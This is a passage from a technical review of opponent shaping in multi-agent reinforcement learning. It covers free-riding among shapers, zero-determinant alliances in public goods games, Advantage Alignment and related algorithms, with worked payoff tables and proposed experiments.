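In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and fell when shapers became the majority. Souly and colleagues attribute the fall to shapers exploiting the remaining learners too heavily. In groups this small, about a third means one shaper among three or four players and one or two among five, so the result is weak evidence on whether a second shaper helps.

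Each added shaper also replaced a naive learner, which affects the total even if shaping works equally well. The table below shows this for a group of five, assuming every shaper always defects and every learner always cooperates.

| Shapers in the group | Each shaper | Each naive learner | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and everyone defects | – | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 26 |
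| 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Every extra shaper lowers the total by 7 because one fewer player cooperates. Under these assumptions, the total could peak at two shapers only if a lone shaper failed to convert all the learners and a second one made up for it. The experiment therefore confounds how well the shapers convert learners with how many learners are left to convert.

As with M-FOS in the two-player game, a higher total doesn't mean that everyone gains. In the table, learners facing three shapers still earn more than they would if everyone defected, but a learner facing four earns less. Khan and colleagues found that a learner also fell below that level against SHAPER in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player −2 a round. The learner averaged −2.8 and SHAPER −0.1. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee,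 Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for DUOS, a new shaper that uses a learned rule to update its strategy. By the end of play, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. DUOS had doubled its reward per round since the start, while the learner's had halved.

In the groups Souly and colleagues studied, shapers scored either about the same as their naive co-players or far higher, with the largest gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. Where the gap is large, the learners' cooperation may benefit only the shapers and harm the learners.

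Shapers could still free-ride on one another in that case, but as in the worked model, they gain less by waiting when the shaping is exploitative. Once the learners in the table cooperate, a shaper that taught them earns the same as one that only defected, so a shaper that waits avoids only the loss the teacher took while the learners were switching to cooperation.

Several shapers can also exploit learners too much. If learners cooperate less when shapers exploit them more, each shaper that defects reduces the learners' cooperation, and the other shapers bear part of the loss. This resembles overfishing, and it matches Souly and colleagues' explanation better than second-order free-riding does, because their shapers took too much from the learners rather than putting too little effort into teaching them.

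### Getting a learner to shovel

In snowdrift, more shapers meant a higher total reward. Shovelling reduces the group's total by the same amount whether one player does it or several share it, so the total rises only if the road is blocked less often. Souly and colleagues suggest that additional shapers help to settle which naive learner will be exploited. With four shapers and one learner, for example, there is only one learner to exploit.

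The shapers presumably got a learner to shovel by refusing to shovel themselves. If so, shaping and waiting are the same behaviour in this game. While the road is blocked, a shaper that refuses to shovel loses no more than any other player, so it gains nothing by leaving the refusing to others. The game resembles a war of attrition in which the learner gives in because it adjusts to the shapers' behaviour.

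Clearing the road benefits everyone, including the learner that does it, since shovelling alone is better than leaving the road blocked. In that sense the shapers bring about a public good. That learner may still be worse off than it would be in a group of naive learners that share the work.

### A split between two shapers

In the threshold games, two shapers succeeded only in groups of three. One cooperated and the other defected, which left the naive learner to provide the second contribution. The table gives the payoffs that follow from each game's rules.

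| Three players | Tragedy of the commons | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating shaper | 2 | 1 |
| Naive learner | 2 | 1 |
| Defecting shaper | 5 | 4 |
| Each player, if all cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Each player, if all defect | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the two shapers contributes, and it earns 3 less than the other. The other shaper's defection helps to steer the learner, although it looks like free-riding between shapers. With one shaper sure to cooperate and the other sure to defect, the learner's choice always decides the outcome, so the learner gains by cooperating. If both shapers cooperated, the learner would do better by defecting.

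Neither shaper can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The cooperating shaper would get 0 if it defected. If the defecting shaper cooperated, it would get 2 instead of 5 in the commons game, or 3 instead of 4 in the stag hunt. Each would prefer the defector's role, as in the game of chicken.

Shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups or when there were more of them. In the four-player commons game, three players must cooperate for the group to succeed. If one of two shapers defects, a learner's cooperation matters only when the other learner also cooperates, so neither gains by cooperating unless the other already does so more than 60% of the time. If both shapers cooperated, only one learner would need to join them, and one probably would eventually. The shapers may have failed because each held out for the defector's payoff of 5, but it is just as possible that training never found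 the strategy in which both cooperate. The total and average scores that Souly and colleagues report don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whose reward counts in training

Whether these shapers had any reason to wait for each other depends on how training scored them. Souly and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that tries many random variations of a network's parameters and moves the parameters towards those that scored well. They describe selection between groups. Each candidate group of shapers plays against copies of the same learners, groups never exchange members, and the most successful groups provide the parameters for the next generation, so "the whole group evolves together".

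Selection between groups can favour shaping even when each shaper would do better by waiting. In case (c) of the worked model, the two potential shapers earn a total of 6.4 if both shape, 4.2 if one does and 2 if neither does. A method that selects groups by their total would therefore produce two shapers. But each agent does better by waiting, so two agents trained on their own rewards would both wait. An experiment that scored groups would miss this free-riding.

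The pseudocode in the appendix doesn't settle whether the shapers shared a reward during training. It has a single running total of reward, not indexed by shaper, and uses it to update every shaper. Read literally, this means all the shapers share one score, which fits the description in the text. But Khan and colleagues used the same notation for a single shaper's own reward, so Souly and colleagues may have carried it over and kept a separate total for each shaper. Souly and colleagues also write elsewhere that shaping methods maximise only their own reward.

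What each shaper learns here depends on which reward guides its updates, not on the fact that groups stay together. If each shaper's parameters vary independently and its own reward guides its updates, the effects of its partners' variations average out over many trials, and it learns to wait if waiting earns it more reward. If the group's total reward guides the updates, it learns whatever is best for the shapers as a group.

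The three-player split fits both ways of scoring. In the commons game, it gives the two shapers 7 in total, compared with 4 if both cooperated. In the stag hunt, it gives them 5. They would get 6 if all three players hunted, but the learner would then gain by defecting, leaving the shapers with 2.

The shapers' behavior in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence that they had individual scores. When a shaper cooperates, it loses 1 and gives every other shaper 2, so two or more shapers with a shared score would gain by cooperating. The shapers exploited the learners heavily, which suggests that they often defected. But shapers with a shared score might also have defected if cooperation weakened their influence on the learners, or if training missed the better strategy.

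Even with individual scores, shapers that always train together can settle into fixed roles, one always cooperating and the other always defecting. Shapers that have never met can't rely on having such roles. Khan and colleagues trained several kinds of shaper against naive learners and then paired them in "IPD in the Matrix". Two SHAPER agents scored about 16 each, far more than two naive learners, but a SHAPER agent and an M-FOS agent scored only 7.3 and 5.1. Two copies of a shaper without memory scored 0.

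Lee and colleagues' results also show how scoring can affect cooperation between shapers. When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, each copy received the average of the two rewards. Copies of DUOS later cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Because training rewarded each copy for the other's gains, this is not evidence that purely selfish shapers would cooperate.

### A test of waiting

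No published experiment since 2023 appears to have repeated the comparison between one shaper and several among naive learners. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) includes a seven-player harvesting game, but always with five copies of the tested algorithm and two exploiters. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* simulates groups of up to ten companies and investors, all of which shape. The companies share one set of parameters, and the investors share another. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) analyses whether a single strategic player can steer learners whose learning rules are fixed, so that player has no other shaper to wait for.

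A direct test could use groups of three naive learners and two agents that can shape. Keeping the number of learners fixed would avoid the problem that each new shaper replaces a potential cooperator. The experimenters would train the two agents on their individual rewards in one condition and on their combined reward in another. They would draw each agent's partner at random from a pool of separately trained agents, so that pairs could not settle into fixed roles. If the agents shaped less when trained on their individual rewards, this would show that they give too little weight to how their shaping benefits each other.

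To find out whether an agent is waiting for another to shape, the experimenters would also need groups in which only one agent can shape and a player that always defects takes the other shaper's place. If an agent shapes in these groups but stops when its partner is another capable shaper, it is leaving the shaping to that partner. If it doesn't shape in either case, shaping probably isn't worthwhile or is too hard to learn.

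The test also needs to measure shaping separately from cooperation, since a shaper may defect most of the time. Lee and colleagues ran a suitable check by replaying their games with DUOS playing its final strategy from the first match onward. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, down from 92.9%, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its strategy between matches. SHAPER adapts through its memory, so the corresponding check is to erase that memory between episodes, as Khan and colleagues did in a two-player experiment. Erasing one agent's memory at a time would show how much each agent adds to the learners' cooperation.

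A further condition could replace one of the two agents with a player that always cooperates but never shapes. If a capable shaper did better by imitating that player than by shaping, it would have a reason to free-ride on the other agent's shaping even while cooperating. Ucl-dark's *Pax*, an open-source library for shaping experiments, already provides much of the software, including matrix games for many players and support for evolutionary training.

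## Alliances that steer a repeated game together

Souly and colleagues' shapers mostly failed to coordinate in groups larger than three, so those experiments don't show what coordinated shapers could achieve. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) derives exactly what coordinated players can achieve with one family of strategies. An alliance is a set of players who agree on a joint strategy from this family, and everyone else in the group is an outsider. The theorems hold whether the outsiders learn, follow a fixed rule or form an alliance of their own, so they also cover joint shaping, in which an alliance faces learners.

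### Rules that tie payoffs together

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. The name refers to a determinant that equals zero in their proof. A player with such a strategy looks only at the last round and then cooperates with a certain probability. Over a long game, this fixes a linear relation between the player's own payoff and the average payoff of the others, whatever the others do:

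others' average = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l.

The slope s determines how closely the others' payoffs follow the player's own. The baseline l is what each player earns if they all use the same strategy.

The rest of this section mostly uses a public goods game with seven players. Each player contributes 1 or nothing in every round, and the pot is tripled and divided equally. A contributor gets back 3/7 of its own contribution, so it loses about 0.57 by contributing. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does.

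The simplest zero-determinant strategy in this game is proportional tit-for-tat. If j of the other six players contributed in the last round, the player contributes with probability j/6. In the long run, the player contributes as often as the others do on average. All players receive the same share of the pot and differ only in what they put in, so the player's payoff equals the others' average, which means the slope is 1.

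The general proof uses a similar idea. From one round to the next, the player's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l − others' average.

If this quantity averaged above or below zero, the probability would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1. The quantity must therefore average out to zero, which gives the relation above. In a game of M rounds, its two sides can differ by at most 1/(φM), where φ measures how strongly the player reacts to each round. With φ = 1, the difference after 100 rounds is at most 0.01.

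Players have less control in short games. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) studies games that may end after any round. In such games, a player can enforce a given relation only if the game is likely enough to continue, and the player's behaviour in the first round also matters.

### Fair, extortionate and generous alliances

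Suppose that k of the n players adopt the same strategy. Adding up their k relations and separating the allies from the outsiders gives

outsiders' average = s_A × allies' average + (1 − s_A) × l,

where s_A = (s(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k).

A fair alliance has a slope of 1, so allies and outsiders earn the same on average. But an outsider that always defects still earns more than one that always cooperates.

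An extortionate alliance sets the baseline at the payoff for mutual defection and chooses a slope s_A between 0 and 1. The outsiders then gain only s_A times as much over mutual defection as the allies do. A generous alliance instead sets the baseline at the payoff for mutual cooperation. If cooperation is incomplete, the outsiders lose only s_A times as much as the allies, relative to that baseline.

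These strategies are small adjustments to proportional tit-for-tat. If three of the other six players contributed in the last round, a fair player has a 50% chance of contributing. With s = 0.85, an extortionate player's chance is 39% if it contributed in the last round and 31% if it didn't, and a generous player's chances are 69% and 61%.

The same strategy has a stronger effect on outsiders as more players adopt it. A lone extortioner with s = 0.85 holds the other six players to an average of 85% of its own payoff. If five players use this strategy, each has four allies among its six co-players, and those allies earn as much as it does on average. The whole shortfall then falls on the two outsiders, who get 55% of what the allies earn. With six allies, the one remaining outsider gets 10%.

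Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, had concluded that collusive strategies of this type generally do not exist. They looked for a relation that two players control through the product of their cooperation probabilities, which requires conditions the players can rarely meet. In Hilbe and colleagues' theory, the allies avoid this difficulty because each enforces its own relation, and the sum of these is the alliance's relation.

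### How many allies are enough

A strategy's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the slopes that an alliance can enforce. In the seven-player game, the conditions that Hilbe and colleagues derived give the following limits.

| Allies | Lowest share of the allies' gain that extortion can leave the outsiders | Values at which the allies can fix the outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|
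| 1 | 61% | None |
| 2 | 53% | None |
| 3 | 42% | None |
| 4 | 22% | 0.57 to 1.43 |
| 5 or 6 | 0% | 0 to 2 |

Allies can extort without limit only if they make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group, where r is the multiplier of the pot. With r = 3, they must be at least two thirds of the group, which means at least five players in a group of seven. The same threshold applies to unlimited generosity, in which the outsiders lose nothing however badly the allies do.

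An alliance can also fix the outsiders' average at the baseline by setting s_A to zero. For this to work for at least one baseline value, the allies must make up at least (n − 2)(r − 1)/(n + (n − 2)r) of the group. That share is 45% here, so four allies are enough.

An alliance with more control doesn't necessarily have more influence on learners. If it fixes the outsiders' average payoff, the outsiders as a group gain nothing by cooperating. Extortion and generosity have the same problem near their limits, where the outsiders' payoffs hardly depend on what the outsiders do.

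Alliances are much weaker in the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough for everyone. If there are seven players and volunteering costs half of the benefit, a lone extortioner must leave the others at least 92% of its own payoff. Five allies must leave the outsiders at least 75%, and six must leave the one outsider at least 50%, because that outsider can always volunteer and keep half of the benefit, while no ally can earn more than the whole benefit. Six allies are also the fewest that can fix an outsider's payoff, and they can fix it only at the benefit minus the cost.

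### Outsiders can still free-ride on each other

Against an extortionate or generous alliance, the outsiders do best as a group if they all cooperate in every round. But the alliance controls only the outsiders' average payoff, so one outsider may still gain at another's expense by defecting.

In the seven-player game, the members of a fair alliance contribute as often as the outsiders do on average. If one of m outsiders starts to contribute, the whole group's average contribution rises by 1/m, and everyone's share of the pot rises by 3/m. Contributing costs 1, so the outsider gains if m is less than 3, breaks even if m is 3, and loses if m is greater. It therefore takes five allies to make contributing worthwhile for each of the two outsiders, whatever the other does.

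For the same reason, five extortionate allies can't use their full power. With s = 0.85, two outsiders who always contribute earn 0.73 each, while the allies earn 1.32. If one outsider stops contributing, its payoff rises to 0.86 and the other's falls to −0.14. Both then have a reason not to contribute, and if both stop permanently, everyone ends up with 0. For each outsider to gain by contributing, s must exceed about 0.89, which leaves the outsiders at least 68% of what the allies earn. The threshold for unlimited extortion therefore overstates what the alliance could get from learners that each maximise their own reward.

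### What happens when the outsiders learn

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, simulated a game in which the pot was doubled and one player kept a fixed strategy while the others adapted. In each step, one of the adapting players tried another of five strategies: always defecting, extortion, proportional tit-for-tat, generosity or always cooperating. The more the new strategy improved that player's payoff, the more likely the player was to switch to it.

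In small groups, the adapting players tended to become cooperative if the fixed player was extortionate, fair or generous, and selfish if it always cooperated or always defected. Proportional tit-for-tat earned the fixed player the most. In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy made little difference, except that unconditional cooperation still encouraged the others to defect. A lone player's influence on learners shrank as the group grew, as its control over payoffs does in the theory. The simulations did not include an alliance of several fixed players, so they don't show whether an alliance would have restored that influence.

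Li and Hao (2018), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, looked for strategies against which no opponent can earn more than it would under full cooperation. A player with such a strategy cooperates as long as everyone else does, but may stop after a single defection. These strategies exist only if the multiplier is more than half the number of players. The multiplier in the seven-player game is 3, which is too low. If one opponent always defects and the other five always contribute, the defector earns at least 15/7, or about 2.14, even if the player trying to enforce cooperation contributes nothing, compared with 2 under full cooperation.

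Li and Hao tested one of these strategies with reinforcement learners in a three-player game with a doubled pot. A single learner soon learned to cooperate when the other two players used the strategy, but two independent learners failed to sustain cooperation when only one player used it. Li and Hao attribute the failure to each learner's environment changing as the other learned. Cooperation returned when the fixed player announced its strategy in advance and the two learners acted as an alliance.

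In that last case, the alliance was between the learners, and a joint learner has no reason to let one member free-ride on the other. But the announcement and the alliance were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. Replacing a fixed player with a learner also changed two things at once. The paper gives a single example of each case.

People learn to cooperate with extortioners too, at least in pairs. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played against computer players with extortionate or generous strategies. After they had time to learn, they cooperated with both at similar rates. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. In an earlier experiment, which Hilbe and colleagues cite in support of generosity, participants cooperated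 twice as much with generous players as with extortionate ones. Neither result is much evidence about alliances, because a two-player game has only one outsider.

### Would anyone join?

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances of different sizes in the seven-player game, with s = 0.85 for the extortionate and generous ones. They averaged the results over 500 groups whose outsiders had random strategies. Extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders, and fair alliances produced the least inequality. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the most by being generous. Fair and extortionate allies retaliate against defection, and their retaliation also hurts other allies. The outsiders in these simulations never changed their strategies, so extortion could not lead them to cooperate.

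A generous alliance also has the most obvious free-rider problem. In a public goods game, outsiders always earn at least as much on average as members, and they earn more until everyone cooperates. The illustration below assumes that the allies are generous with s = 0.85 and that every outsider always defects. Its payoffs come from a formula in the 2015 paper by Hilbe and colleagues.

| Allies | Each ally | Each outsider |
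|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 2.00 | – |

Every new member makes everyone else better off, but only the seventh gains by joining. With five allies, for example, an outsider earns 1.27 and would earn 1.17 as the sixth ally. The last outsider would go from 1.92 to 2. The decision to join therefore resembles case (b) of the worked model, in which a lone shaper achieves nothing, except that here nearly everyone has to join before another member gains by joining.

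Hilbe and colleagues show in their Proposition 4 that when n − 1 players have formed a generous alliance, joining is a best reply for the last player only if the slope s of the allies' strategy exceeds (n − 2)/(n − 1). At exactly this value, the outsider gets the same payoff whatever it does. Above the threshold, s_A is positive, so the outsider's payoff rises and falls with the allies' payoffs. For the outsider to earn more than 2, the allies would have to earn more than 2 too, but 2 is the highest average the group can reach. Below it, s_A is negative, so the outsider earns more when the allies earn less. The proposition assumes that full cooperation gives the group its highest total and full defection its lowest, so it doesn't apply to the volunteer's dilemma.

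For seven players, the threshold is 5/6 (about 0.83), so an alliance with s = 0.85 is just above it. With s = 0.8, an outsider that always defected would earn 2.14, while the six allies would earn 1.31 each. For eight players, the threshold is 0.86, so s = 0.85 is too low. As groups grow, generous alliances must therefore become almost fair to be stable.

Hilbe and colleagues also write that once a generous alliance reaches a critical mass, it makes generosity the best choice for outsiders, whatever the remaining outsiders do. Proposition 4 proves this only for the last outsider. With s = 0.95, a sixth player would also gain by joining if the other outsider always defected, raising its payoff from 0.55 to 0.64. But it would earn more, 0.77, by staying out and contributing in every round, because the five allies would contribute more often in response. Members of a stricter alliance also earn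 less while it is incomplete. Against two defectors, five allies earn only 0.29 each with s = 0.95, compared with 0.68 with s = 0.85.

Members of an incomplete alliance can free-ride too. Hilbe and colleagues showed that allies must have the same slope to enforce an exact relation, but can have different baselines. Suppose that one of five generous allies with s = 0.85 lowers its baseline from 2 to 0 while two outsiders always defect. Its payoff rises from 0.68 to 0.78, and the other four allies' payoffs fall to 0.48. It free-rides on their generosity even though it still reacts to the outsiders. In a complete alliance, the same change would lower its payoff from 2 to 1.97.

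Even a complete alliance can break down slowly. When everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as generous players. In the 2015 simulations of whole populations, unconditional cooperators could therefore replace generous players by chance, and defectors could then spread.

Hilbe and colleagues left open how alliances form. They suggest that it depends on what the members want, since players who dislike inequality would have little reason to leave a fair alliance even if they could earn more outside it. Their 2015 paper adds that alliances are costly and themselves need an evolutionary explanation. The theory specifies exactly how much influence an existing alliance has, but it assumes that the first members will join at a loss.

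## Groups in which every agent is learning-aware

An alliance of the kind Hilbe and colleagues analysed needs outsiders whose behaviour it can steer. If every agent in a group is learning-aware, each is both a possible shaper and a possible target. Most studies of this situation have only two players, so they can't show whether one shaper would leave another to shape a third agent.

### One weight for every co-player

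Advantage Alignment works with any number of players, although *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* derives it for two. An ordinary learner takes an action more often if its advantage is positive, meaning that it turned out better than usual. Advantage Alignment replaces this with a modified advantage. For agent i at time t, it is

Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Pᵢ(t) · Σⱼ Aⱼ(t),

where j runs over the co-players and β sets the strength of shaping. Pᵢ(t) is agent i's accumulated past advantage, the sum of γ^(t−k) · Aᵢ(k) over all earlier times k. The discount factor γ is below 1, so older steps count for less.

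Suppose one of eight agents can take an action that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the payoff of each of the other seven by 0.3, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's past advantage adds up to 2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.18 × 2 × 2.1 = 0.26, so it learns to take the action. If its past advantage adds up to −2, the modified advantage is −1.26, and it learns to avoid the action faster than an ordinary learner would. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, this rule produced a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

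The weight Pᵢ is the same for every co-player, whether or not that co-player contributed to the agent's past gains or losses. With two players this doesn't matter, because only one co-player could be responsible. In a larger group, the formula gives an agent no particular reason to single out a free-rider.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, instead have agents track their co-players separately. Each agent, called a Reciprocator, tracks how much a co-player has raised or lowered its expected reward, minus what it has done in return. During training, it gets an extra reward for evening out the difference, whether by helping or harming the co-player. This gives each agent a private motive to shape, much like the preference for punishing that Diekmann and Przepiorka found in people.

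Even so, a persistent free-rider could escape retaliation, because a Reciprocator measures a co-player's influence against that co-player's own usual behaviour. If an agent always free-rides, free-riding becomes its usual behaviour and it eventually owes nothing. Zhou and colleagues delay this by estimating the usual behaviour from several past episodes. They tested Reciprocators only in two-player games.

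*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves, again for two players, that the shaping term vanishes when the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. The method therefore preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones. If this also holds for larger groups, the shaping term would not move a group out of an equilibrium in which one agent makes all the effort and the others wait.

The evidence for the method is mixed. Lee and colleagues rebuilt it and could not reproduce the tit-for-tat result in any of six training runs, though they had no original code for that experiment, so the fault may lie in their reconstruction. However, the method has worked in settings much larger than the prisoner's dilemma, including the seven-player harvesting game mentioned earlier. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also applies it to language models.

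### Five companies and three investors

By default, the simulation in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* has eight agents: five companies and three investors. It covers 100 years. Each year, investors choose which companies to fund, and companies choose what share of their capital to spend on mitigation, which makes extreme heat, heavy rain and drought less likely. A company that spends a share u ends the year with capital proportional to

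(1 − u) · (1 − X·L),

where X is the number of climate events that year and L is the share of its capital that the company loses in each. The company alone bears the cost, through the first factor. The probability of climate events depends on what all the companies together have ever spent, so every company benefits through the second factor, and investors benefit through their holdings. Each company would therefore like the others to do the mitigating. This is first-order free-riding. Second-order free-riding would mean leaving it to others to get companies to mitigate.

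Mitigation poses a dilemma only if it works well enough to be worth paying for, but not so well that a company gains by paying for it alone. With the simulator's original settings, companies that spent the "cooperative" 0.5% of their capital on mitigation ended up with a total market wealth of about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for self-interested learners. Because the spending left the group poorer, a company that refused to spend that much was not free-riding. The study multiplied the parameter for mitigation's effectiveness by 70 to create a dilemma.

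Under the new settings, Advantage Alignment agents finished with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including ordinary learners in groups whose investors received a bonus for backing companies that mitigate. They also spent the least on mitigation. They spent when climate risk rose and then stopped spending, while ordinary learners spent too much at the wrong times. If free-riding had been the ordinary learners' main problem, they would have spent too little.

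Sharing parameters during training also prevented free-riding among the shapers. Any change in the strategy of one company using Advantage Alignment also changed the strategies of the other four, so no company could learn to leave mitigation to the rest. The companies divided the cost of mitigation, but companies with the same parameters would tend to do that anyway. Parameter sharing alone doesn't explain the higher total wealth, though, since ordinary learners did worse when they shared parameters.

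Part of the cooperation may come from an estimation error. Early in training, an agent's play improves faster than its estimate of how well it usually does, so its past advantage tends to be positive. The agent then gives positive weight to everyone's gains. If βγ times the average past advantage equals 1, this part of the formula is the same as maximising the group's total reward. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have steered the group away from mutual defection. This bias makes an agent temporarily altruistic, so the result is weaker evidence about purely self-interested shapers.

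The study also trained ordinary learners on the sum of everyone's rewards, which removes any reason to free-ride. They still failed to find the best outcome in groups of more than four, whereas Advantage Alignment found it in groups of up to ten. The study suggests that this is because agents in larger groups find it harder to tell how their own actions affected the total. A large group can therefore do badly even if nobody in it has a reason to free-ride.

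The study did not test groups in which only some agents shape, but the formula suggests what might happen. If one company had its own parameters and dropped the shaping term, it would count only its own advantage, so it would stop mitigating and still benefit from what the other four spend. If those four responded by mitigating less, they would hurt themselves too, because they all face the same climate. Investors could target the free-rider alone by moving their money to another company. But this would lower one company's advantage and raise another's by a similar amount, so the changes would roughly cancel out in the formula's sum. The shaping term would therefore give investors little reason to move their money, and the free-riding would probably go unpunished.

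### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two shapers can end up cooperating rather than in a stalemate, even though a shaper does best against a naive learner by extorting it. Meulemans and colleagues explain why, and Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. All of the tests were two-player prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds.

They first trained an agent only against fixed opponents, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent adapted to how its opponent played. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more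 within a game, and training reinforced this until both cooperated.

The same thing happened without separate stages when agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents, without being told which they were facing. When Weis and colleagues identified the opponent at the start of each game, or left out the fixed opponents so that the population contained only learning agents, the agents ended up defecting. In both cases the agents no longer needed to adapt during a game, so extortion could not work. Cooperation between these shapers therefore depended on regular games against opponents that were not shapers.

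Lee and colleagues' results partly support this. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners were among the lowest scorers when they played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. Those trained against both naive learners and each other averaged 2.99 a round, where full cooperation earns 3. However, when Lee and colleagues reconstructed Meulemans and colleagues' method without access to the code, they reproduced its success at shaping naive learners but not its results in mixed populations.

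### What a third player would change

None of these experiments includes a third player. In a pair, the agent that applies the pressure also receives all the cooperation that results. In a larger group, that agent shares the cooperation with others and may not be able to produce it alone.

The table below shows how much a player gains in the long run by switching from constant defection to constant cooperation. It uses the payoffs of the worked model, in which a player earns 2 for each cooperating co-player and gives up 1 by cooperating. Some players use proportional tit-for-tat, cooperating as often as their co-players do on average, and the rest have fixed strategies.

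| Players in the group | Co-players that reciprocate | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |

A single reciprocator can make cooperation worthwhile in a pair, but not in a group of three. In a group of five, two are enough, so if four agents reciprocate, any one of them could switch to cooperating unconditionally without changing what the fifth does. Once everyone cooperates, the agent gets the same payoff either way, so its training gives it no reason to stop reciprocating or to continue. Reciprocity could then fade until too few reciprocators remain to make cooperation worthwhile. In a pair, an agent that stops reciprocating is soon open to exploitation, which gives it a reason to start again.

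Shapers can have a free-rider problem even in two-player games if a learner meets several partners. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm shows why. Their naive learner plays B games in parallel and averages over them before it updates, so a single action by the shaper has only 1/B of its usual effect on the learner. The algorithm makes up for this by crediting the action with the shaper's later rewards in all B games.

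This works because the same shaper plays every game. If B different shapers each played one game against the learner, each would still have 1/B of the influence but would benefit in only one game. Each shaper's private incentive to teach the learner would fall by a factor of B, although the shapers as a group would gain as much as before. The worked model has the same gap between private and group benefit.

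Weis and colleagues' agents partly avoid free-riding because they adapt to each opponent from scratch. What a co-player learns during a game benefits only the agent that taught it, so this kind of shaping is not a public good. Changes to the co-player's parameters, however, carry over to later games, where other partners can benefit from them.

### A gift nobody sees

Agents can fail to help each other even when they would lose nothing by helping. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested pairs of agents on a small grid with two doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn another 1 if they open both doors. The first agent to find the key should therefore use it and then drop it for the other. The gift is hidden because an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has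 already held it. The giver loses nothing by dropping the key, because it has no further use for it once its own door is open.

All nine algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tested opened both doors less often than random agents. Several stopped dropping the key. Simple policy-gradient learners, which adjust their behaviour directly towards higher reward, began to succeed once they could see their own previous action, but their success rate fluctuated widely.

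Malenfant and Richards then derived a correction to the learning rule that accounts for how the shared reward depends on the other agent's changing behaviour. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy, on the grounds that both agents have the same best policy. It produced the steadiest learning. In the version published in 2026, they also report that two variants of LOLA were less stable and, over all of training, typically succeeded less often than uncorrected learners. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, the pair learned more slowly and succeeded less often, but its results still fluctuated less.

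Self-correction does not steer the co-player, so it isn't shaping in the sense used here. The task can't show free-riding either, because neither agent gains by keeping the key. Adding a third agent and a third door would not change this. Two agents would then have to drop the key, and nobody would earn the shared reward if either kept it. Neither could therefore leave the job to the other. To test free-riding, the task would need to make giving reduce the giver's own reward and let more than one agent provide the same gift.

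Shaping effort may still be hidden, because a bystander can see a learner cooperate without being able to tell whether another agent taught it to. Agents would then find it hard to reward those that shape or penalise those that wait for others to do it.

### Shapers that did not train together

DUOS, Lee and colleagues' shaper with a learned update rule, also plays two-player games. After each match of 20 rounds, a neural network takes the agent's observations as input and adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in response to each possible outcome of the previous round. The input never includes the opponent's payoffs, strategy or learning rule. DUOS trained against copies of itself 40% of the time, naive learners 40% of the time, and opponents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected the rest of the time.

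In self-play, each copy received the average of the two copies' payoffs. Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With averaging, both copies get 2.5 in that case. A copy therefore does better by cooperating whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2.5) or defects (2.5 instead of 1), so the conflict between individual and common interest disappears. In a larger group, giving every shaper the shapers' average payoff would likewise remove any reason for one shaper to leave the work to another.

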